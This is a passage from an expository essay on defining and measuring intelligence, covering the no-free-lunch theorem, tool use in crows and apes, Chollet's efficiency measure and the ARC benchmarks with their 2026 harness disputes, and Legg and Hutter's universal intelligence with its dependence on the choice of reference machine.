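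Four cards are enough to show why. Each card is red or green on its hidden side, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rows of cards, and we count all of them as equally likely. A learner turns over the first two cards, finds that both are red, and has to predict the other two. One learner expects more of the same and predicts two reds. A contrary learner predicts two greens. Four of the sixteen rows fit what they have seen:

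| Remaining cards | Correct predictions, "more of the same" | Correct predictions, "contrary" |
|---|---|---|
| red, red | 2 | 0 |
| red, green | 1 | 1 |
| green, red | 1 | 1 |
| green, green | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 8 | 4 | 4 |

Any other method also gets four out of eight, because each remaining card is red in two of the rows and green in the other two. More experience does not help either. After the third card, the fourth is still as likely to be red as green.

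If the schema weighted all possible problems of this kind equally, every system would score exactly at chance. Since an effective response has to beat chance, no system would count as intelligent, and the definition would be useless.

The result depends entirely on the assumption of equal weights, which does not seem to hold in our world. Suppose nine rows in ten come from a factory that makes all four cards red or all four green, equally often, and only the tenth row is random. After two reds, the next card is red about 97% of the time. The learner who expects more of the same does very well, and the contrary learner does much worse than chance.

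The theorem therefore limits what the definition can require, but doesn't refute it. A system can respond effectively to a new situation only if the situation shares regularities with others and the system's assumptions suit those regularities. Success requires prior knowledge in this broad sense, which is why Chollet builds it into his measure of intelligence instead of trying to eliminate it. The schema also ranks systems relative to a kind of world, so the contrary learner might rank higher in a world where colours usually alternated.

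The theorem applies less directly when a system already knows how its actions work. A chess player who knows the rules and assumes they won't change can work out that a move gives checkmate without predicting anything from past games.

### Success on the first trial

Animal researchers have to judge whether a situation is new to an animal without knowing much about what it has done before. In the early twentieth century, their main dispute was whether animals solve problems only by trial and error, as Edward Thorndike held. Wolfgang Köhler looked for evidence against Thorndike's view by putting obstacles between apes and their food. According to *Problem Solving*, his most successful ape, Sultan, faced a banana out of reach with two sticks lying nearby. After a few minutes he joined the sticks and used them to pull the banana in.

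Success on the first trial in a new situation is informative because trial-and-error learning keeps the responses that brought good results, and the animal has no earlier results in that situation to learn from. Halina explains this with terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. "Skinnerian" creatures learn by trial and error, so they usually have to fail in a new situation before they succeed. "Popperian" creatures try out actions in an internal model first and can discard the worst ones without performing them, so success on the first trial suggests a Popperian creature.

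Success on a first trial rules out only learning from that one situation. The animal might have been lucky, inherited the response, or learned it elsewhere. A first trial may also include many responses. Halina describes a raven that wants food hanging from a branch on a long string. The raven pulls up some string, steps on it to hold it, reaches down for more, and repeats this until it has the food. Each pull brings the food visibly closer, so even on its first trial the raven has feedback to guide every pull after the first.

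### The crow that bent wire

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. A captive crow called Betty and a male had been choosing between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away. Betty bent the straight one into a hook and lifted the bucket with it.

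The researchers ran further trials with a single straight wire, 9 cm long, on top of the pipe. Ten of the 17 trials ended when a bird got the food, and the researchers called these "valid". The other seven, which they called "invalid", ended when a bird dropped the wire irretrievably down the pipe. Betty got the food in nine of the valid trials with a wire she had bent, and the male got it once with a straight wire.

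Betty succeeded in nine of all 17 trials. People often take her success rate to be nine out of ten, but that figure counts only valid trials, which were defined as those in which a bird succeeded. Nine out of 17 is still impressive, and a dropped wire may show clumsiness more than a lack of understanding. Betty usually wedged one end of the wire in sticky tape and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. On average, she started bending the wire 35 seconds into the trial and began using the hook six seconds after making it.

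These trials all came after Betty had already bent a wire successfully, so only the original episode tested her on something new. In all but one case she tried the straight wire first, for about 15 seconds on average, and made the hook only after it failed. She learned from the failure that she needed to try something else, but not what to try, so a good second response might still deserve credit, although she would get none under a strict reading of "first response".

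Weir and colleagues based their case that hook-making was new to Betty on what they knew of her past. She had used hooked wires that they supplied but had not seen anyone bend one. Her only experience with flexible material in the laboratory was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. They also thought that her method was unlike any reported in wild crows and unlikely to work with natural materials. But Betty had hatched in the wild and came to the laboratory as a juvenile, so they could not know everything she had done or seen.

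In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that wild-caught New Caledonian crows bend their tools too. By then many people had come to see Betty's feat as strong evidence of insight, although the original report was cautious (Science News, *Betty the crow may not have invented her hook-bending tool trick*). The new finding suggests that she may have applied a technique common in her species to an unfamiliar material. According to IFLScience, the researchers speculate that a bend helps a crow keep the tip of its tool in view. If Betty bent her tool for that reason, she could have made a hook by accident.

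Other evidence makes it harder to dismiss the feat as habit. In 2009 a team led by Nathan Emery repeated the experiment with rooks, which are not known to use foraging tools in the wild. *Tool-bending birds prompt 'clever crow' rethink*, from the University of St Andrews, notes that the rooks also bent wire into hooks to lift a bucket. An inherited habit of bending tools can hardly explain that. In later tests at Oxford, Betty had to straighten a piece of metal to reach food, so a bird that simply bent whatever it held would have failed. She reshaped the metal appropriately on four of five trials. Here too, on at least one trial, she probed several times with the unmodified metal before reshaping it.

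Betty could change a tool's shape when it failed, in more than one direction and with materials she hardly knew. This is evidence of flexible behaviour in a partly new situation. It does not show insight in the usual sense, which would require her to have worked out in advance that a hook would lift the bucket. The experiments so far cannot distinguish that explanation from a practised technique plus some trial and error.

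### Does an inherited or learned basis make behaviour unintelligent?

Many people thought the 2016 finding counted against Betty's intelligence. This reaction fits what Halina calls the Standard View, according to which researchers must rule out inborn programmes and associative learning (learning to link a stimulus with a response or an outcome) before they call an animal's behaviour intelligent. Halina thinks this view is mistaken because both processes contribute to flexible behaviour in animals and people.

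One of her examples concerns ducklings, which learn what to follow soon after hatching, a process called imprinting. Researchers showed newly hatched ducklings a pair of objects that were either alike or different. When the ducklings later saw new pairs, they preferred those whose objects had the same relation as the original pair. The ability to imprint is inborn, but no duckling could have inherited or stored a response to the new objects.

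Halina also doubts the standard example of rigid instinct. The naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving a digger wasp's cricket away from her burrow forty times. Each time, she dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect the burrow again. But Fabre noted that some wasps did not do this, and later observers found that wasps adapted, sometimes after a few trials. One study found that people who are better at associative learning tend to score higher on general intelligence, even after accounting for working memory and processing speed.

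Most of this is consistent with the schema, which excludes situations for which a system has an inherited or stored response but lets the system use inherited abilities or learned associations to deal with other situations. Since the no-free-lunch theorem implies that every successful learner starts with some assumptions, it would be odd to hold inherited ones against an animal. If Betty inherited a tendency to bend tools, her situation was less new than people thought, so her success is weaker evidence of intelligence, though what she did may still have been intelligent.

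Halina's other conclusion is harder to reconcile with the schema. She argues that no precise definition of intelligence will work across species, because every mind makes trade-offs and more of one ability often means less of another. Research by Alison Gopnik and colleagues suggests that children do better than adults on problems that require an unfamiliar hypothesis, because adults tend to prefer a familiar one even when it fits the evidence less well. But that preference presumably saves adults time and mistakes where the familiar answer is usually right. Whether children or adults score higher under the schema therefore depends on how many situations of each kind it includes, and Halina would say that the right mix differs between ways of life. Someone can still choose a mix and calculate a precise score, but the ranking will partly reflect that choice.

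## Chollet's measure and the ARC tests

How well a system handles a new problem depends partly on what it already knew, so a fair comparison between two systems has to account for what each knew beforehand. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, used this idea to formally define a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. He later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests developed from the definition.

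Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise a program's skill at one task without making it better at anything else. A company that wants a better chess program, for example, can write more chess knowledge into it or have it play millions more games. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and she must have used a more general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a program that reached her standard through built-in knowledge or extra practice. In Chollet's view, people who call such a program intelligent confuse a process with its product, because the intelligence was in the programmers' work and the program is the result.

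### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, an intelligent system practises a task, gets feedback, and produces a "skill program", a fixed way of doing that task. The skill program then runs on its own in new situations from the same task. Its average score there is the skill the system has acquired.

With the subscripts left out, and a small *p* for probability, his formula is

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ ( *p* · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ) ]

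- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task.
- *ω* is the value that the person using the measure places on reaching that level. Someone interested in humanlike intelligence would give no value to tasks that are irrelevant to people.
- Σ adds up the courses of practice that bring the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each. If the system sometimes fails to get there, these probabilities add up to less than 1 and its score falls.
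- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what practice required.
- *P* is prior knowledge, or how much of the solution the system contains before practice begins.
- *E* is experience, or how much relevant information, new to the system, the practice offered.

Chollet measures *GD*, *P* and *E* by the length of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of something is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Suppose the shortest skill program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long. If 800 bits are enough to produce it given everything in the system's initial state, that state supplies the other 200, and *P* is 200/1,000, or 0.2.

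To find *GD*, we also give this person the shortest program that would have handled all the practice situations perfectly. If 800 bits are still missing, *GD* is 0.8. If that program also handles the new situations, *GD* is 0, because the task required no generalisation. Chollet describes *GD* as the share of the solution that these materials explain, but his fraction gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument depends on that second meaning.

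Chollet gives an example of how the simplest rule can fail. A learner sees two points on a line, one at −0.75 labelled "false" and one at 0.15 labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, at −0.1, is labelled "true". The rule misclassifies it, but storing both earlier points and copying the label of the nearer one would have given the right answer. That method takes more space to write down, and Chollet regards the extra length as necessary for being ready for the unexpected.

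Experience is the sum, over every step of practice, of the new information the system could have learned from that step. Suppose a fast learner absorbs everything useful in a course from the first ten exercises, while a slow one needs all hundred. The last ninety count as experience only for the slow learner, because the fast one had nothing left to learn from them.

### Two learners compared

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a single task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.8. Both have prior knowledge of 0.2, but one needed experience of 0.2 and the other needed 0.6.

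| | Prior knowledge | Experience | Difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 |

The fast learner scores twice as high in this simplified comparison, which leaves out the value of the task, the average over other tasks and the probability of success. If the fast learner reached the required skill in only half of its possible courses of practice, and the slow learner always did, both would score 1.

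The table also treats difficulty as a property of the task, but in the full formula it depends partly on the system. Any part of the solution that a system already contains doesn't count towards difficulty, so a system with prior knowledge of 0.2 can face a difficulty of at most 0.8. If the slow learner had started with prior knowledge of 0.6 and needed experience of only 0.2, its total would still be 0.8, but its difficulty could be no more than 0.4 and its score no more than 0.5. Prior knowledge therefore counts against a system twice in Chollet's formula, because it adds to the total and also limits the difficulty.

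### Learning and the initial state

Under the first-response schema, practice on a puzzle adds nothing to a system's score for that puzzle. Chollet's measure mostly concerns how well a system learns from practice. In the earlier example, system A went from 60% to 70% over ten attempts and system B from 20% to 95%. If 90% counts as solving a puzzle and practice stops after ten attempts, B gets some credit and A gets none. If 60% is enough, A needs no practice, but it may still score poorly because it probably started with most of the solution. Chollet writes that intelligence "must involve learning and adaptation", and that a system that could do a task well from the start would get a low score on it.

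Chollet's measure still includes first responses. Once practice ends, the skill program is tested on new situations and the system gets no more feedback, so skill is measured by responses made without further learning.

Another difference is that behaviour alone does not determine the score. Two copies of a learning program could be identical except that one has a file on its disk with a finished solution to the task. The program never opens the file, so both copies give the same output for every input and learn at the same rate. But *P* depends on what someone could extract from the initial state, whether or not the system uses it. For the copy with the file, *P* is therefore close to 1 and generalisation difficulty is close to 0, so that copy scores almost nothing.

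This seems harsh, because a student with an unopened answer book in her bag is no less clever for carrying it. Chollet could exclude information that never affects what the system does, but then anyone applying the measure would have to find out which parts of the system produce its behaviour. Even so, his definition refers to what a system contains at the start and leaves open what kind of processing turns that into skill, so it is not psychologism in Block's sense.

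Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest possible would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general procedure can determine which of those run forever. Chollet proposes a computable approximation instead. He also thinks it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge and stating what that knowledge is. He presents his definition as a useful one and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

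### Coloured grids

Chollet's 2019 paper came with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has to build the second from scratch, including its height and width. Test-takers originally had three tries.

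Chollet designed the tasks to hold the terms in the formula's denominator steady. Every task has its own rule and only a few examples, which limits experience. The tasks assume only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or acquire very early, such as simple counting, simple geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and agents have goals. They use no words or learned symbols. Chollet also kept 200 of the original 1,000 tasks private, so that neither a system nor its developers could have encountered them in advance.

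*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained it on the public training tasks, which Chollet's original rules allowed.

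ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format, but its rules take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for an average task, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24% of the tasks. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

### Games without instructions

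ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or aim. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) describes the change as a move from adapting across tasks to adapting within one, since the player must now act, watch what happens and revise.

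The designers wanted each game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the other games in the set. To check for overlap within the set, they asked whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each separate solution took 1,000 lines, a joint program of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest that the games were too alike. This check is a practical test similar to Chollet's measure of difficulty, but it compares the games only with one another, not with what a particular player knows.

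The designers also rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some lucky successes on the opening level, which serves as a tutorial. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The other 110 are private, and they are harder than the public games and designed to work differently.

To set a human baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco to play games they had never seen. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

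A system's score depends on how many moves it makes. For each level, the foundation uses roughly the median number of moves among the people who finished it as the baseline. It then divides the baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the other two scores 6/15, or 40%.

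Exploratory moves count like any others, which offers a way to avoid the problem that probes pose for the first-response schema. A probe adds one move but lowers the total if it saves more than one later. Because only moves count, a system may reason between them for as long as it likes without losing points, although Chollet had listed computation, time and energy among the other resources that a measure of efficiency could include.

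The baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it excludes people who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The best score at release was 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Six months later the best score was 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model. All the scores below come from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models.

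| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minimal prompt, no tools supplied | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | High reasoning effort | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, maximum effort | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's adapter, high effort | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes the model's moves to the game and controls what the model can remember from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two used in September. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for all companies, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long game instead of dropping it.

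With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even when AI systems could finish the games. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The two September scores were still current on 28 October, when the news site EconoTimes reported them side by side. In November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a general index of model ability. No ARC-AGI-3 score is known for either model.

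### The model or the software around it

OpenAI had complained about the official harness on 29 July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

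Critics instead attributed most of the score to the software around the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that, with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness.

Both the harness and the model affect the score. At maximum effort, changing only the harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6%. Under the Standard harness, changing the model from Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even with retained reasoning and compaction, and on the easier public games, Sol reached only 38.3%. OpenAI built the harness used for that result, so it may differ in detail from ARC Prize's adapter, but such details are unlikely to explain so large a gap between the models.

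There is also a good argument that the adapter does not add intelligence from outside. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move would do badly at these games too, and letting her remember it would not tell her anything about the rules. Chollet's formal set-up supports this argument, because his intelligent system includes an internal state and a procedure for updating it after feedback. A harness that discards the system's reasoning interferes with that procedure.

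A harness that contains strategies for the games is different, since it gives the system its designers' knowledge. Chollet made roughly this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if the testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

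The distinction is harder to make in practice. In March the foundation had argued against harnesses by citing a result from Duke University researchers, whose software let a model run code to search its record of past moves. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that success on games the designers had seen does not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game is among the three that the foundation says the researchers worked with. Taken at face value, then, the harness worked on one unseen game and failed on another, which is weaker support for the foundation's conclusion.

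The foundation had planned to use no harness for official scores, but it now reports results from both of September's harnesses. It had also predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from harness research into their own products, as happened when a technique for prompting models to reason step by step developed into OpenAI's o1. The boundary between a model and its software therefore depends partly on how a company packages them.

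Some much larger claims for harnesses deserve caution. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, announced a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. Such a figure means little unless we know which games the system played and what its designers knew about them. The foundation itself published a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves.

### Preparation for the format

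A system might also do well because its developers trained it on thousands of similar games. In Chollet's terms, this would raise its prior knowledge and lower the generalisation difficulty, so the same test result would show less intelligence. The ARC score has no term for prior knowledge. It counts moves, a rough stand-in for experience, and relies on the design of the games to keep prior knowledge equal.

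That design failed at least partly for the earlier tests. In 2019 Chollet expected that ARC tasks would be hard to generate artificially, but the team that won the 2025 competition trained its system on synthetic data. The foundation describes how a company could go further by having a model invent tasks, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, and repeating this for millions of tasks. It believes something like this happened with leading models, intentionally or not.

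Its published evidence is modest. ARC stores colours as numbers, and while solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC. Gemini's training data evidently included ARC material, which is unsurprising for a public test several years old. The example doesn't show how much ARC material it was trained on, or whether it could have solved the tasks without any.

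The results of July 2026 fit the suspicion, since Claude Opus 5 scored over 90% on both grid tests and 30.16% on the games. They also fit a simpler explanation. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to explore and discover a goal, and the grid tests did not, so a system could do worse on it without having prepared specially for the grids.

The question is open for Astra. The private games differ from the public ones, so memorised solutions would not have been enough. But while ARC Prize can refuse a harness built for the test, it can't tell from a score what a company trained its model on. The format was also public. A preview had been available since July 2025, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports over a million games played. Human testers had some preparation too, since anyone who has played a video game knows that keys move things and that later levels build on earlier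 ones.

In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the steps it planned to take. ARC Prize interprets this as an ability to turn unfamiliar games into symbolic models. The notes are better evidence of how Astra played than an explanation given afterwards, because under the Standard harness the model relied on them for later moves. But they don't show whether it had learned to take such notes by practising on similar games. A test in a format that no developer had seen would provide more evidence. If special preparation explains most of Astra's score, the score should fall sharply on that test, even on games that people find no harder.

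### What ARC Prize and OpenAI claim

Both organisations relate the result to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people may look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and "it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes both Brockman and Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation. In OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt called Astra the best model his organisation had tested and "a meaningful step change".

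ARC Prize is more reserved in its published analysis. It credits Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalization" and accepts that the model has met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but says it is not claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had also warned at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

That caution is right by its definition. Astra learned these games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them, a remarkable result even if some of its skill came from preparation. But matching people's efficiency at one family of games falls far short of matching it at any skill a person can learn, and Chollet's formula averages over whatever range of tasks its user chooses.

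## Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), published twelve years before Chollet's measure, proposed a measure that counts only what a system achieves, regardless of what it knew beforehand. It adds up the reward the system can expect in every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler environments more weight.

### From a list of definitions to one sentence

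Legg and Hutter found three features that recur in the definitions of intelligence they had collected. Intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

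Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention reasoning, planning or learning, although many other definitions do. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. An agent that couldn't plan would fail in environments that require planning, so it would score lower. A machine might also succeed through abilities that people lack.

Novelty is also missing from Legg and Hutter's definition. They thought that "a wide range of environments" covered what Drever meant by novel situations, but an agent could succeed in a thousand very different environments without any of them being new to it, if its designers had prepared it for each one.

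### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. If the agent controls a robot, the robot's legs are part of the environment, because the agent only sends them instructions.

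Legg and Hutter chose reward because it can convey a goal without language, as when a trainer gives a dog a treat for doing a trick correctly. Different environments reward different behaviour, so the single goal of earning reward can represent many specific goals.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if she is right. With fair coins her best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will eventually notice and change her guess.

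Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on when counting stops. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with another that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 in each, and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds their totals are about 90 and 36. Their totals are equal at about 640 rounds, and from then on the explorer is ahead. To avoid choosing a stopping point, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Some of these environments give most of their reward early, and others spread it over a long time.

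### The formula

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 if each number is two more than the last. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth value is 58, which would be marked wrong on a test.

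They measure an environment's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, another name for Chollet's algorithmic complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to be written for some particular computer, called the reference machine, which can be any machine capable of running every possible program. Each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight, so the weight is 2 to the power of −*K*. The intelligence of an agent π is then

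Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ)

The sum runs over all admitted environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in each. Like the first-response schema, the formula is a weighted sum of successes. But *V* covers the agent's whole time in the environment, and a rule sets the weights, which the schema left open.

A complex environment may still be easy, because it may give the full reward whatever the agent does, even if its observations are intricate. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity, because an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and they want agents that favour simple guesses to do better on average.

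The guess can still be unlucky. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note after every "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible person would say "yes", but this time the stranger has decided to shoot anyone who does. A dim person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The formula allows for such cases by averaging over environments, and the dim person's method would do badly in most of those that start this way.

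The resulting ranking of simple agents is sensible. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that looks two steps back usually does better still. Legg and Hutter say they don't know how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

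AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest on the scale. No computer could run AIXI, which considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, gives the simpler ones higher probability, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the weights make the score depend almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them. The number sequence is weak support for Occam's razor, because people who write such puzzles deliberately choose simple patterns.

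### Three environments and two machines

Suppose there are only three environments, X, Y and Z, with complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. Real environments would need much longer programs. Agent P earns the full reward of 1 in X and nothing elsewhere, while agent Q earns the full reward in Y and Z and nothing in X.

On another reference machine, the shortest program for X might take 5 bits and the shortest for Y only 3, even though the agents and environments are the same.

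| | Original machine | Other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of X | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Weight of Y | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| Weight of Z | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Score of P | 0.125 | about 0.031 |
| Score of Q | about 0.035 | about 0.129 |

P scores over three times as high as Q on the original machine, but a difference of two bits is enough to reverse the ranking, and Q scores over four times as high as P on the other machine.

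The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula. Any such machine can imitate any other if it is first given an interpreter, a program that translates between them, so changing machines changes complexities by at most the length of an interpreter. Mathematicians often treat this difference as unimportant, and 100 bits are negligible for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But in the formula each added bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an interpreter of 100 bits allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

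Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could change the ranking. They suggested using a simple one, and expected the choice to matter little for highly intelligent agents. The example partly supports this, because an agent that mastered X, Y and Z would score about 0.160 on both machines. The choice can still change the ranking of agents with different strengths, like P and Q.

### Why the problem is general

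Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem was in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that for any computable agent, there is a reference machine on which the agent scores arbitrarily close to the highest score possible on that machine. They used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards count for less.

The proof uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what some chosen agent would do. After the first departure, it never gives any reward again. Leike and Hutter call weights that favour such an environment "dogmatic". If the chosen agent never does anything, then on a machine that gives this environment enough weight, an agent that does nothing gets nearly the highest possible intelligence score.

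AIXI can do just as badly. For an AIXI built for one machine, there is an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and all the others share the remaining 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The theory allows these weights because it requires only that every environment get some weight and that the total not exceed 1.

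Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. So if two agents perform differently in any environment, each must beat the other in at least one. Either can therefore score higher if the machine gives enough weight to an environment where it does better.

### Can anyone choose the right machine?

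The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural. The obvious remedy is to use a natural machine, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rate machines by how easily others could imitate them, which would have identified the natural ones without anyone having to choose them, but the ratings never settle to fixed values. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short interpreter. As Leike and Hutter point out, someone still has to choose the standard machine.

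For a related theory of prediction, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on one machine. That would at least make published scores comparable, as agreeing on the metre did for lengths. But the choice of machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, while the choice of unit never changes which of two rods is longer.

A stricter reply is to accept only results that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) takes this approach in a different theory built on the same mathematics. The approach works well for theorems about prediction, but it would leave almost no results about the intelligence measure, since Leike and Hutter's second result implies that if two agents perform differently, no ranking of them holds on every machine.

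*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, acknowledges that the choice of machine may matter in practice. It also suggests that a different machine could shift the weights towards tasks that people care about. This seems the most promising reply, but it makes the choice of machine much like the values that Chollet lets the user assign to tasks. The measure would then depend on human interests, which Legg and Hutter had hoped to avoid.

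Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, applies a version of this idea by using a language model as the reference machine. His test asks for the continuation of sequences such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". A bare computer would need a very long program to express the rule behind this list. A language model needs only the phrase "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", which takes few bits because the words are likely ones. Difficulty measured in this way had a correlation of −0.79 with the performance of twelve language models, so they did worse on the problems rated harder. The result shows that a chosen reference machine can be useful, but not that the choice is neutral. For example, a model trained on human writing would be an odd standard for testing a crow's intelligence.

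### A score that nobody can calculate

Even with the machine settled, nobody can calculate an agent's score, because the formula depends on shortest programs, as Chollet's does.

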